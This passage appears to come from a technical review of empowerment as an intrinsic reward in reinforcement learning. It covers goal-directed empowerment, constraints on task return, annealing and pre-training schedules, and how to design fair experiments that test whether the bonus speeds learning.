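A minimum in every state doesn't guarantee a minimum return for the episode, because $Q$ assumes that the agent will act optimally once the current sequence is over. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the return may fall at most 1 below the optimum. Waiting for one step and then heading for the goal lowers the return by exactly 1, so waiting is allowed. The same is true at every later step, so the agent can meet the minimum in every state it visits and never reach the goal.

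In the tunnel experiment, the local values give little indication of whether the agent reaches the goal. The mean task value over all states is −14.61 at μ = 0.03, where the agent stays at the tunnel's entrance, and −13.88 at μ = 0.17, where it reaches the goal. The means differ by less than one point, although the agent at the entrance loses another point at every step it stays there.

A designer who needs the task finished should therefore put the minimum on the return of the policy that the agent actually follows.

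### What commitment costs in options

The gridworld experiments show more about how a goal reduces an agent's options. In most of them, the agent can step in four directions or stay. A step succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise the agent slips to one side. Each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the goal.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani define regret as the optimal value of a state minus the mean value under the goal-directed distribution. On a 9 × 9 grid with a horizon of two steps, these were the averages over all cells:

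| μ | Mean task value | Mean regret | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.40 | 1.78 | Climbs to the nearest peak of ordinary empowerment |
| 0.25 | −8.08 | 1.45 | Always reaches the goal, through well-connected cells where possible |
| 128 | −6.63 | About 0 | Follows the optimal policy |

With μ = 0, the average cell has 1.93 bits of empowerment. As μ rises, regret and empowerment both fall towards zero. At μ = 128, nearly every cell has close to 0 bits, but four cells keep about 0.4 bits because several sequences starting from them are almost equally good for the task.

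The regret figures assume that the agent keeps its options open for only two steps and then behaves optimally. An agent that kept choosing actions in the same way would incur regret repeatedly.

In a 23 × 23 maze with μ = 1, the loss is greatest along a straight line of cells leading towards the goal in each of three rooms. These cells have lower goal-directed empowerment than the cells on either side because one direct route from them is clearly best, while from the neighbouring cells the agent can usually combine two perpendicular directions in any order and arrive at about the same time. Empowerment along the lines also falls as the agent gets closer to the goal, since fewer alternative routes remain.

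Cells next to walls also have fewer options, as they do under ordinary empowerment. The drop is larger when the wall stands between the cell and the goal, because the wall blocks movement toward the goal and the task almost rules out movement away from it.

### Noise, delayed choices and moving goals

Another experiment offers the agent two goals on a 13 × 13 grid. The route to one goal crosses penalty cells, which subtract 1.5 from the return instead of 1, and the route to the other crosses noisy cells, where the chance of slipping is 20% instead of 1%. With μ = 10.2, the agent takes the noisy route, as an optimal policy would, but with μ = 6.7 it accepts a penalty to avoid losing control.

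Under both settings, the agent first follows the same central column of cells, from which it can still reach either goal, and turns toward one goal only when it has to. Catenacci Volpi and Polani call this delayed commitment. The delay does not seem to hurt performance in this map, because the agent with μ = 10.2 takes the same route as an optimal agent. The experiment shows that the method favors postponing a choice, but not that postponing improves the result.

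The test with moving goals comes closer to measuring a benefit. On an 18 × 18 grid, the shortest route to the goal runs through a tunnel. With μ = 0.03 and a horizon of three steps, the empowered agent goes around the tunnel. After five to eight steps, the goal jumps to a random cell, and each agent recomputes its policy by its own method. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the empowered agent did no worse than the optimal one after the jump, and possibly slightly better.

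This is weak support for giving up task return to stay empowered. Scoring starts when the goal moves, so it leaves out anything the agent lost by taking a longer route before then. The agents may also take different routes afterwards, because the empowered one may detour again on its way to the new goal. Giving both agents the optimal policy once the goal moves would isolate the benefit of the better starting position.

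### When open options are worth their cost

Suppose the open route takes 4 extra steps but saves 10 steps if the goal moves along the way. The detour lowers the expected number of steps only if the chance of a move is above 40%. If the goal is fixed, any detour taken to keep options open only adds steps.

The saving also depends on where new goals appear. Empowerment favours central places, and *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* notes that these suit goals that may appear anywhere. If new goals usually appear in one corner, a designer would do better to send the agent there. If the possible goals and their probabilities are known, the agent can maximize its average task value over them without empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) also considers unknown goals. It proves that, under certain assumptions, an assistant that maximizes a person's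 long-horizon empowerment guarantees a lower bound on the reward the person gets on average.

A method that doesn't use empowerment provides better evidence that spare options can be useful. In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) trained ten policies for a simulated walker to behave as differently as possible while each earned at least 90% of the best known return. They then changed the walker's body or surroundings, tried each policy ten times, and kept the best one. After small changes, it did about as well as a single policy trained only on the task. After large changes, it scored 1.5 to 2 times as much. Until a large change occurred, the 90% minimum kept the loss of return small.

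Goal-directed empowerment is harder to apply than DOMiNO, which learns from experience. It needs the true transition probabilities, a finite set of states that the agent can fully observe, and a task that has already been solved. With five actions and a horizon of four steps, it must evaluate 625 action sequences in every state. Because each sequence is fixed in advance, the calculation may also undervalue states where the agent could correct a slip along the way. Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest that approximations from ordinary empowerment could extend the method to continuous worlds, but they test the method only on grids.

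### Empowered skills for table tennis

An earlier method applied a similar idea to continuous robot movements. Gabriel, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *Empowered Skills*, wanted a table-tennis robot that could return the ball in many ways, because an opponent can learn to counter a robot that always plays the same shot. The designer first chooses an outcome, such as where the ball lands. The algorithm then maximizes

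$$J(\pi)+\beta H(O),$$

where $J$ is the expected task reward and $H(O)$ is the entropy of the outcome. If each movement has one definite result, this entropy equals the information that the choice of movement passes to the outcome. The policy is a bell curve over the settings of a whole stroke, and each update may change it only by a limited amount.

The simulated robot had a nine-jointed arm and earned more reward the closer the ball landed to a target near the table's edge. Gabriel and colleagues compared their method with REPS, the standard algorithm it builds on. The table gives means over five runs. (The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, so only the differences matter.)

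| Method | Outcome entropy (nats) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| REPS | −8.12 | 18.12 |
| Empowered skills, β = 10 | −3.71 | 17.69 |
| Empowered skills, β = 100 | −2.90 | 17.41 |
| Empowered skills, β = 1,000 | −1.65 | 10.54 |

As with the four actions, the first added options reduce the reward only slightly. With β = 10, the robot gains 4.4 nats and loses 2% of the reward. Raising β from 100 to 1,000 adds 1.2 nats but loses almost 40% of the reward, and some shots end in the net. Requiring an average reward of at least 17 would have ruled out β = 1,000, and nobody would have needed to know what β means to set that requirement.

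As β rose, the robot also moved the centre of its shots from the target towards the middle of the opponent's side, where more widely spread shots still land on the table. When Gabriel and colleagues made the ball's speed the outcome instead, the speeds varied more and the landing points much less.

In a separate reaching task, a five-jointed arm had to touch a target, and the outcome was the final position of its middle joint. With β = 100, those positions covered an area more than 220 times as large as with REPS. The average reward was slightly lower, but rewards varied so much between runs that the difference means little.

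No opponent played against the robot, so the experiments show that its behavior varied but not that this gave it the expected advantage. As under the joint objective, the robot also has to use its options to increase the entropy term. By contrast, goal-directed empowerment uses varied action sequences only to measure what the agent could do, and the agent's actual policy takes one action in each state.

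### Constraints on the whole return

Methods for curiosity and other intrinsic rewards put the constraint where the tunnel example needs it, on the return of the policy itself. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, maximize task reward plus an intrinsic bonus, on condition that the policy earns as much task reward as the best policy trained for the task alone. With a multiplier μ on this condition, the agent learns from

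$$(1+\mu)R+r^{\text{int}},$$

where $r^{\text{int}}$ is the intrinsic bonus. Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so their algorithm, EIPO, trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses its return as the standard. When the combined policy earns less task reward than this reference policy, μ rises. When it earns more, μ falls and the bonus counts for more.

In the hub with a goal reward of 10, the agent waits forever at β = 0.7 and γ = 0.9. Under EIPO's rule, a reference policy that reaches the goal would earn 10 while the waiting agent earned nothing, so μ would rise. Once μ passed 0.26, the goal would be worth more than the bonuses the agent gives up by leaving, and the agent would leave.

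Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games with the curiosity bonus RND, but not with empowerment. With a fixed weight, the bonus didn't help overall, since the probability that it beat training on task reward alone was 0.49. With EIPO, the probability was 0.65 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67). On a smaller set of games, they tried several fixed weights for each game, and none worked consistently. EIPO's gains were less consistent with a different curiosity bonus, so the method may need some retuning for each kind of intrinsic reward.

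The constraint can fail because it depends on the reference policy. If the task reward is so sparse that the task-only policy never finds the goal, that policy's return is zero, and an agent can satisfy the constraint by waiting in the hub forever. These sparse-reward tasks are also the ones where a designer most wants a bonus.

*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) found that a weak reference is a problem in practice. On 29 simulated robot tasks with hand-designed helper rewards, EIPO beat training on the task reward alone but did not beat training on the helper reward alone. The paper's method, HEPO, uses the policy trained on the helper reward as the reference, and it beat that policy with a probability of 62%. Twelve graduate students also wrote rewards for a cabinet-opening task, and HEPO beat ordinary training on the same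 reward in nine of the twelve cases. HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the optimal policy.

Copying HEPO's choice of reference would not get the agent out of the hub. Engineers write helper rewards to lead towards the task, but a policy trained on empowerment alone would stay in the hub and earn no task reward, so the minimum task return would be zero. A demonstration, a scripted solution or a required success rate would make a better reference. *CIM* (2022) instead updates its constraint based on the agent's learning progress, so it doesn't need a good minimum at the start.

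A constraint can also be easier to tune than a fixed weight. Zahavy and colleagues compared the two using the same measure of diversity. As they varied the weight, the walker's policies jumped from very diverse but poor to ones that were good but nearly identical, with little in between. Varying the required fraction of the best return gave a smooth trade-off. Designers still typically use a fixed weight and tune it by hand, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

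### Reward as a means

In all these methods, the designer cares about the task and uses the intrinsic term either to serve it or to choose among behaviours the task leaves open. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) reverse this priority in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, a review of theories of animal behaviour. In their account, the animal has one permanent intrinsic objective. Drives such as thirst and goals such as reaching a well serve it temporarily, and food and water matter because they let the animal keep acting.

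One of their arguments is that reward functions are arbitrary. An engineer who builds a dishwashing robot has to weigh speed against breakages, noise and energy use, and the weights may be wrong once the robot moves to a student canteen. Another is that a set of competing rewards needs a further reward to decide between them, and so on without end. They also argue that reward maximizers settle into narrow routines, while rats will leave a cage with free food to explore a maze. The rat example is not conclusive, since exploring may lead to more food later, and the review acknowledges that a reward maximizer can explore for this reason.

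Their main example of an intrinsic objective is the maximum occupancy principle. The agent maximizes the discounted sum of the entropy of its actions and, with an adjustable weight, the entropy of the resulting states. A dead agent can no longer vary its actions, so the agent has a reason to eat. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues simulated such an agent in four rooms with food in the corners (*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, 2022). While it had energy, it roamed through all the rooms. When its energy ran low, it went to the food with almost no variation in its behavior. An agent that maximized food stayed near one source most of the time.

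Suppose the agent in the hub has a battery that lasts 20 steps, and visiting the goal recharges the battery instead of ending the episode. Maximizing discounted empowerment then gives the agent a reason to visit the goal even without a task reward, but only when the battery is nearly empty.

Maximizing occupancy and maximizing empowerment still lead to different behavior. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* compares them on a 5 × 5 grid with uncertain food supplies in two opposite corners. Agents that maximize occupancy switch between the corners, while agents that maximize empowerment mostly stay near one, where they have more control.

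Moreno-Bote and colleagues prefer entropy to empowerment partly because entropy adds up over time, which allows a Bellman equation. The mutual information between whole sequences of actions and states doesn't add up this way. Their objection applies to multi-step empowerment but not to the sum of one-step terms in Leibfried and colleagues' joint objective.

This ordering is difficult for engineers to use because most tasks don't improve the agent's own options. A dishwashing robot designed only to keep itself moving would wash dishes only if doing so got it electricity. A minimum task return creates the missing connection artificially. Goal-directed empowerment already has the structure that the review describes, with information as the objective and the task as a condition on it, but the condition comes from the designer rather than from the agent's need to survive.

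## Using empowerment early and then withdrawing it

A designer doesn't have to keep the empowerment term throughout training. Leibfried and colleagues expected it to help most while the policy is still poor. In their conclusion, they wrote that the most promising direction for future research was changing the balance between reward and empowerment during training. They also suggested that agents trained on empowerment first might transfer better to several tasks.

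A temporary empowerment bonus is attractive because once its weight β reaches zero, the optimal policy is again the best policy for the task. As β falls, the possible loss of task value shrinks in proportion, because a policy that is optimal for the combined reward never gives up more task value than the largest total bonus it could collect.

Withdrawing the bonus makes less sense if the bonus is meant to keep the agent ready for a new goal, because the agent then loses its incentive to stay ready.

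### Lowering β during training

Suppose β falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the first half of training. In the hub with 2 bits of empowerment, a goal reward of 10 and γ = 0.9, the agent should wait forever while β is above 0.56 and enter the goal at once when β is below it. The best behaviour therefore changes about 22% of the way through training. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.05 and the change comes at about 47%, just before the bonus disappears.

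| Share of training | β (per bit) | Return from entering at once | Return from waiting forever | Loss from waiting one step before entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 12.0 | 20.0 | −0.80 |
| 22% | 0.56 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 0.64 |
| 50% or later | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 1.00 |

(All returns are for γ = 0.9.) The best behaviour changes abruptly even under a gradual schedule, but the early evidence for the change is weak. At 25% of training, waiting one more step lowers the return by less than 1%, which a noisy learner could easily miss. A real agent would probably switch some time after 22%.

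### Old bonuses in the value estimates

The agent's value estimates can also lag behind β. Suppose β drops from 1 to 0 in a single step, and the agent uses Q-learning, moving each estimate a tenth of the way to its target. Its estimate is 20 for waiting and 12 for entering. The target for waiting is 0.9 times the current estimate, so each update lowers that estimate by only 1%. The agent needs 51 updates before entering has the higher estimate. At γ = 0.99, the estimate for waiting starts at 200 and the agent needs about 2,800 updates.

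In *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, Morere and Ramos (2020) tested how much these leftovers matter. Their bonus was a penalty of 1 for repeating an action in the same state, so the result is evidence about exploration bonuses in general, not empowerment specifically. In a gridworld with a cliff, they set the bonus weight to zero after 30 episodes and stopped all learning. The agent that had learned from the sum of reward and bonus then performed far worse. The test is harsh because an agent that can't learn can't correct its estimates.

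Morere and Ramos address this by learning two value functions, $Q$ for task reward and $U$ for the bonus, and choosing the action with the highest $Q+\beta U$. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) had already noted that this split lets a designer switch exploration off immediately. In a version of the taxi problem, Morere and Ramos stopped exploration once the agent had scored above 0.1 in five consecutive test episodes. Afterwards, agents with separate value functions averaged 0.08, while agents with a single one averaged −33.26, with large differences between runs.

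Garg and colleagues get the same benefit by using separate networks for the task critic and the bonus, so the critic contains no leftover empowerment when β reaches zero. ACIE lacks this protection because soft actor-critic learns one value function from the combined reward.

*Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that old bonuses in a replay buffer can delay the change further. Suppose the program stores the sum $R+\beta E$ in a buffer that can hold all the data from the first half of training. At 22% of training, the current β is 0.56, but the average stored β is 0.78 and doesn't fall to 0.56 until 44%. Storing $R$ and $E$ separately, and multiplying $E$ by the current β when sampling, fixes this.

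### Habits formed under the bonus

Correct values don't help an agent that has never seen the goal. On the map with the room and the two-cell corridor, the agent needs three steps to get from the corridor's mouth to the goal. Suppose a large bonus has taught it to return to the room, and it picks a random action on 5% of its steps. With five actions to choose from, it steps forward by accident 1% of the time, and does so three times in a row about once in a million attempts. An agent that acted entirely at random would succeed once in 125 attempts. When β reaches zero, the first agent may know no more about the task than it did at the start, and its exploration rate has usually fallen by then.

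*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) studied a similar conflict with novelty bonuses. In its hallway task, the agent has to find a goal and then stay there, while the bonus rewards it for moving on. The bonus disrupted training if it faded slowly and had too little effect if it faded quickly, and the right speed depended on the task.

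They proposed training two policies. One learns from the task reward plus the bonus and collects all the data. The other learns from the same data using only the task reward, so it never has to unlearn the bonus. The table gives returns averaged over all of training for the A2C algorithm with a bonus for rarely visited states. DeepSea is a grid in which the agent must keep moving right, despite a small penalty, to reach a reward in the far corner.

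| Task | No bonus | One policy with the bonus | Separate policy for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, goal 30 cells away at the end | 0.28 | −0.33 | 0.55 |
| Hallway, goal 30 cells away with 30 cells beyond | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| DeepSea, 20 × 20 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

In both hallways, the bonus lowered performance when a single policy learned from it. The separate policy recovered some or all of the loss. In DeepSea, where exploring leads to the reward, the single policy did better. Schäfer and colleagues attribute the separate policy's instability to the growing difference between the actions it would choose and those the data-collecting policy takes.

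The method would help in the hub if the first policy sometimes reached the goal by accident, because the second policy could learn from those few transitions. In the long corridor, the second policy would have nothing to learn from.

### Schedules tied to progress

A schedule based on time can end before the agent has found the goal, or continue long after. Morere and Ramos tried the schedule $1/(1+ct)$, where a larger $c$ withdraws the bonus sooner. With a very large $c$, the agent quickly converged to a fairly good policy, but with a moderate $c$ it did worse at first and later found a better policy.

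The alternative is to lower β when performance reaches a target, as in their taxi experiment. With empowerment, this rule can fail to lower β at all. If β starts above the threshold in the hub, the agent never enters the goal, so its success rate stays at zero and never reaches the target. A designer can avoid this by starting β below the threshold or by adding a deadline. The designer can also test the policy that β = 0 would give, but this requires separate task values, because a single value function can't show what the agent would do without the bonus.

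Unlike a novelty bonus, empowerment doesn't fade by itself, so the designer has to choose when it ends.

Annealing β is also harder with a learned empowerment estimate, because the estimate is least accurate at the start of training, when β is largest. Dai and colleagues therefore raised the weight on empowerment during training instead of lowering it. Garg and colleagues avoided the problem by training the estimator beforehand.

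There is little direct evidence that annealing empowerment works. Garg and colleagues report that lowering their bonus weights to zero by the midpoint of training gave better results than holding them constant, but they publish no curves for that comparison. Their bonus also doesn't reward waiting, so the result may not apply to a bonus the agent collects at every step. No published experiment appears to compare an annealed and a constant per-step empowerment bonus on the same task.

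### Pre-training on empowerment alone

Pre-training is the extreme case of the schedule, in which the agent learns first from empowerment alone and then from task reward alone. Schneider and colleagues tested this in a gridworld with five actions (four moves and waiting) and episodes of 32 steps.

They first computed the empowerment of every cell. They trained a capacity-maximizing policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using those values as the reward. To get a capacity-achieving policy, they ran the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm in each cell and trained a network to imitate the resulting action probabilities. Each network then became the starting point for learning the task. A reward for randomness in both phases kept the policies from becoming too fixed. Without this reward, an agent that had learned to stand in the best-connected cell might rarely have left it.

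For REINFORCE and actor-critic, they fine-tuned each pre-trained agent separately on every possible goal, which took 835 runs per algorithm (167 goals with five random seeds each). REINFORCE raises the probability of actions that preceded high returns, and actor-critic does much the same but replaces part of the observed return with a learned estimate of value. The agents trained with these two algorithms saw only their own position. Two other algorithms, PPO and DQN, learned from images that showed both the agent and the goal, with a new random goal in each episode.

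With REINFORCE, the lead of the capacity-maximizing policy over the capacity-achieving one is a surprise in light of the theory that Schneider and colleagues present, which favours the capacity-achieving policy. It uses another way of writing one-step empowerment:

$$E(s)=\min_{\rho}\max_a D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,\rho\big).$$

Here ρ is a distribution over next states. The capacity-achieving policy produces the ρ that minimizes the largest distance to any action's outcome. In a dead end, choosing among the five actions with equal probability produces a ρ that is 2.32 bits from leaving and 0.32 bits from staying. The capacity-achieving policy makes both distances 1 bit, so no outcome is very far from what the agent already does.

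But the argument covers only one step at a time, and reaching a goal takes many steps. In a corridor, an agent following the capacity-achieving policy for a one-step horizon wanders back and forth. Starting from a dead end, it takes 155 steps on average to reach a cell ten steps away, but an episode lasts only 32 steps. On open ground, the policy chooses all five actions equally often, roughly as an untrained network does, so it can give an initial advantage only near walls.

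The capacity-maximizing policy gives the agent a better starting position. On a line of 11 cells, for example, the other cells are on average 5.5 steps from an end but only 3 from the middle. A central start helps most when goals are equally likely everywhere, as they are in the experiment, which averages over 167 goals. For a single goal in a remote corner, the same start could be a handicap, but the average would hide this.

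With REINFORCE, the gain from pre-training shrank when a fixed horizon was too short or too long, while discounted empowerment did well.

### Testing the variance explanation

The benefit differed between algorithms:

| Algorithm | Effect of capacity-maximizing pre-training |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Clearly faster learning |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | Gain as large or larger |
| Actor-critic | Faster learning, but a smaller gain |
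| PPO | No clear gain and no harm |
| DQN | Faster learning and better final performance |

Schneider and colleagues also call the differences for PPO and DQN comparatively minor, so the gain in the last row is modest. In a second gridworld, where the agent slipped to one side 20% of the time, they tested only REINFORCE, and pre-training with a five-step horizon helped again.

They suggest that empowerment works like variance reduction. REINFORCE learns from the returns of whole episodes, which depend on many random actions, so its updates are noisy. Actor-critic and PPO already reduce this noise in other ways, so pre-training would help them less. The benefit of pre-training does decline from REINFORCE to actor-critic to PPO, which fits this explanation.

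Two other results don't support the idea that pre-training helps by reducing the variance of policy updates. A baseline already reduces this variance by subtracting the expected return from the observed one, yet pre-training helped at least as much with a baseline as without. DQN doesn't use these noisy policy updates, but pre-training still improved both its speed and its final performance. Schneider and colleagues didn't measure the variance of the updates, so the explanation remains a guess.

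A simpler possibility is that the pre-trained agent finds the goal sooner. If only the goal cell gives reward, every return is zero until the agent gets there, so a baseline has no variance in the returns to reduce. A better starting policy would still help at this stage, so the benefits of the two could add up. Recording the number of steps before the first reward and the variance of the updates would help distinguish between the explanations.

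PPO's lack of improvement may also have little to do with the algorithm. PPO and DQN were tested on a different task from the other agents, with images and changing goals. Some of those goals are close to the agent by chance, which makes a first reward easier to find. The empowerment of a cell is also the same wherever the goal is, so pre-training does not train the network to follow a moving goal.

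DQN's gain is also puzzling because its pre-trained network estimates future empowerment, so it starts the task with the kind of outdated values that cause trouble after annealing. Schneider and colleagues ask why this works but don't answer. High initial estimates may encourage the agent to try actions until experience corrects those estimates. For a learner with a table of values, Wiewiora's result means that starting this way is similar to potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the optimal policy. The agent also had 1.25 million steps to correct its estimates, unlike Morere and Ramos's agent, which had to stop learning.

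The evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests. The 835 runs per algorithm appear to share only five pre-trained agents, so they provide much more evidence about performance across different goals than about how reliably pre-training works. Pre-training was also compared only with training from scratch, so another pre-training signal, such as novelty, might have done as well.

### What pre-training costs

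The comparison with training from scratch excludes the environment steps used for pre-training. For REINFORCE and actor-critic, pre-training took 16 million steps, as many as fine-tuning. For PPO and DQN, it took 1 million, compared with 1.25 million for fine-tuning.

For a single goal, pre-training can't reduce a REINFORCE agent's total training steps on these numbers. It uses 16 million steps and would save at most 16 million, even if the agent then needed no fine-tuning. With PPO or DQN, it would have to save more than 80% of the fine-tuning run to reduce the total. Pre-training is easier to justify when many goals share it. Spread over 167 goals, 16 million steps come to about 96,000 per goal, or 0.6% of a fine-tuning run. In general, pre-training reduces total steps when the number of tasks exceeds the number of pre-training steps divided by the steps saved per task.

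The step count also leaves out prior knowledge. Schneider and colleagues computed empowerment from the gridworld's true transition rules. Anyone who has those rules can solve each of the 167 tasks by value iteration, without taking any steps in the environment. The experiment therefore tests whether empowerment gives a good starting policy, but not whether it saves effort overall.

Learning empowerment from interaction removes the need for the rules but can take far more steps. Ji and colleagues used about a billion environment steps to train their agents in Crafter. If starting from these agents saved 10 million steps per task, it would take about 100 tasks to save as many steps as the training used. They didn't fine-tune the agents on a task reward, so the actual saving is unknown. Garg and colleagues' estimator needs recordings but no new environment steps. Their comparison is fair on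 this point because the agents without a bonus learned from the same recordings.

For a single task, annealing is easier to justify than pre-training. The agent works on the task from the first step, so an ordinary learning curve already includes the time it spends training with the empowerment bonus. The only addition needed is any data or computation used to estimate empowerment beforehand.

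## Testing whether empowerment made learning faster

An agent with an empowerment term may learn faster because of the empowerment, or because it has a better model of its environment, more carefully tuned settings or more data than the agent it is compared with. Few published experiments separate these explanations.

### What a fair test holds fixed

The score should include only task reward, since an agent can gain empowerment while neglecting its task. The experimenter counts the environment steps each agent needs to reach a level of task performance chosen in advance, because which agent appears to learn faster can depend on the level. For example, an agent with an empowerment bonus might reach half the maximum return after 100,000 steps and 90% of it after 500,000, while an agent without the bonus reaches the same levels after 200,000 and 400,000 steps. The bonus would then halve the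 learning time at the lower level but lengthen it by a quarter at the higher one.

Results also vary with the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the agent's random choices. The table shows how far apart two agents' average scores must be for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level in a two-sided t-test. The differences are measured in standard deviations between seeds, and I assume the standard deviation is the same for both agents.

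| Seeds per agent | Smallest significant difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 0.94 |

With four or five seeds, an experiment can easily miss a moderate benefit, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that empowerment does nothing.

Both agents need the same amount of tuning. If the experimenter tries three values of β, they should also try three values of one setting, such as the learning rate, for the agent without a bonus.

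The most direct baseline is the same agent without the empowerment term. Two more baselines help narrow down the cause of any gain. An agent with an entropy bonus shows whether more random actions would have been enough, and an agent with a novelty bonus shows whether any incentive to explore would have worked.

The comparison should also account for the extra networks, computing time, recorded data and known transition rules that a count of environment steps leaves out. An agent that needs 20% fewer steps but 30% more computation per step uses 4% more computation overall. That may be worthwhile on a real robot, where steps are slow and cause wear, but not in a fast simulator.

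### Early gains on simulated robots

In 2019, Leibfried and colleagues tested their two methods, EAC and ACIE, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. EAC optimizes the joint objective, and ACIE adds a bonus from a second learner to SAC's reward. The researchers ran each agent with ten random seeds and compared the results with SAC and two other standard algorithms of the time, DDPG and PPO.

Both methods initially learned faster than the baselines on three pendulum tasks. On harder tasks, early gains appeared only in some cases. EAC learned faster on Ant, a four-legged robot, and ACIE had an early lead over SAC on Hopper and Humanoid. EAC beat DDPG and PPO on every task except Hopper, but DDPG has no result on Ant because it failed to learn the task at all. Neither method consistently beat SAC.

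SAC is the most important baseline here because EAC and ACIE both extend it. PPO discards its data after each update, while SAC and EAC reuse theirs, so EAC would probably need fewer steps than PPO even without empowerment.

The comparison of ACIE with SAC is easier to interpret than that of EAC with SAC, because ACIE and SAC use the same main learner and differ only in the bonus. ACIE's gain still might not depend on empowerment. In Hopper and Humanoid, the episode ends when the robot falls, so any positive bonus per step rewards staying upright. Testing an agent with a constant bonus of the same average size would show how much of ACIE's gain came from this. The bonus terms in EAC and SAC probably differ in weight as well as in kind, which makes it harder to tell what caused a difference between them. None of the agents had a novelty bonus.

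The tuning slightly favoured the new methods, because the trials that set their weights included HalfCheetah, a running robot that also appears in the results. Leibfried and colleagues used the settings from the original SAC paper for SAC, changing only the reward scale.

HalfCheetah also shows how much seeds can matter. SAC scored lower there than in its original publication. Other researchers had run into the same problem and eventually attributed it to different seeds. Leibfried and colleagues argue that their comparison is still valid because every algorithm used the same seed settings. But using the same seeds doesn't remove the noise, because a seed can be lucky for one algorithm and unlucky for another.

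The methods also need more computation. SAC trains four networks and EAC trains six, while ACIE trains ten because it runs a complete EAC learner beside SAC. Learning curves plotted against environment steps don't show the extra computation.

### Reading a curve that can't fall

Leibfried and colleagues base their conclusions on the figure that shows the best return so far, not on the one that shows current returns. Both use averages over the last 100 episodes. The two figures can rank agents differently, as in this invented example:

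| Stage of training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, current return | 20 | 60 | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Agent A, best so far | 20 | 60 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Agent B, current return | 10 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 85 |
| Agent B, best so far | 10 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 85 |

At the end, agent A leads by 90 to 85 on best return so far, although its current return is only 50. In a single run, an agent first reaches a given return at the same stage on both the best-so-far and current-return curves. Here, A reaches 60 at stage 2 and B at stage 3. The best-so-far figure is therefore reasonable evidence of faster early learning, but the figure with current returns is the better measure of final performance.

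Best-so-far curves also favour erratic agents. Leibfried and colleagues checked their SAC against published scores at 500,000 steps. A run of that length contains 500 full episodes of 1,000 steps, enough for five separate 100-episode averages. If an agent's true performance is constant, the best of five independent averages will typically exceed it by about 1.16 standard deviations of such an average, so agents with noisier returns get a larger boost.

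Both figures show averages over 100 episodes. When episodes run to full length, this covers 100,000 steps, so a rising curve lags behind the agent's real performance by about 50,000 steps. The lag is smaller for a robot that falls early, because its episodes are shorter. The averaging can therefore understate the lead of an agent that has already learned to stay upright.

The shaded bands around the curves show one standard error on each side of the average, so they stop overlapping once two averages differ by more than two standard errors. With ten seeds, the averages must differ by about three standard errors to be significantly different, so a visible gap between the bands isn't enough to show a significant difference.

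Chance may also explain some of the scattered gains. Testing two methods on at least eight tasks gives 16 or more comparisons with SAC, and about one in 20 would look significant even if empowerment had no effect. The gains on the pendulum tasks are more convincing because both methods showed them and because empowerment and the task reward are aligned on those tasks.

### Runs that never succeed

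If learning speed is measured by the number of steps a run takes to reach a fixed level of reward, the measure is undefined for runs that never reach it. In their experiments with small grid worlds, Massari and colleagues recorded ten million steps for such runs. They set the required level at an average reward of 1, the maximum, over the last eight episodes.

This convention matters most in the task with three rooms, where the empowerment-like bonus cut the average number of steps tenfold. All ten runs with the bonus succeeded, while the baseline's average of 6.7 million steps and standard deviation of 4.3 million suggest that about six of its ten runs never did. Counting each failure as 20 million steps instead would have raised the ratio between the averages from 10 to about 19. The bonus clearly helped (p < 0.001), but the number of successful runs would describe the benefit better than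 the ratio.

In the key-and-door task, the baseline and the empowerment-like agent each failed only in their third run. Massari and colleagues repeated their analysis without any agent's third run. The curious agent was then significantly faster than the other two, but the empowerment-like agent was still not significantly faster than the baseline (p = 0.27). Dropping that run is questionable because an exploration bonus is supposed to prevent this kind of failure.

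The design isolates the effect of the bonus better than most, because all three agents used the same learning algorithm and the curious agent serves as the novelty baseline that the MuJoCo experiments lacked. Neither bonus was better in general, since each clearly beat the other in one task.

The agents still differed in network size, which could explain part of the difference in results between the bonuses. Massari and colleagues tuned the networks by hand for each task, and in the key-and-door task they gave the curious agent's network 512 hidden units and the empowerment-like agent's predictors 32. The paper's abstract mentions four grid worlds, but the results cover only three.

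### Ignoring what the agent can't control

Empowerment can also help an agent select which information to keep. In *Information Prioritization through Empowerment in Visual Model-Based RL*, Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots from camera images with unrelated videos playing in the background. Their agent, InfoPower, compresses each image into a short code and learns to predict the next code from the current one and the action.

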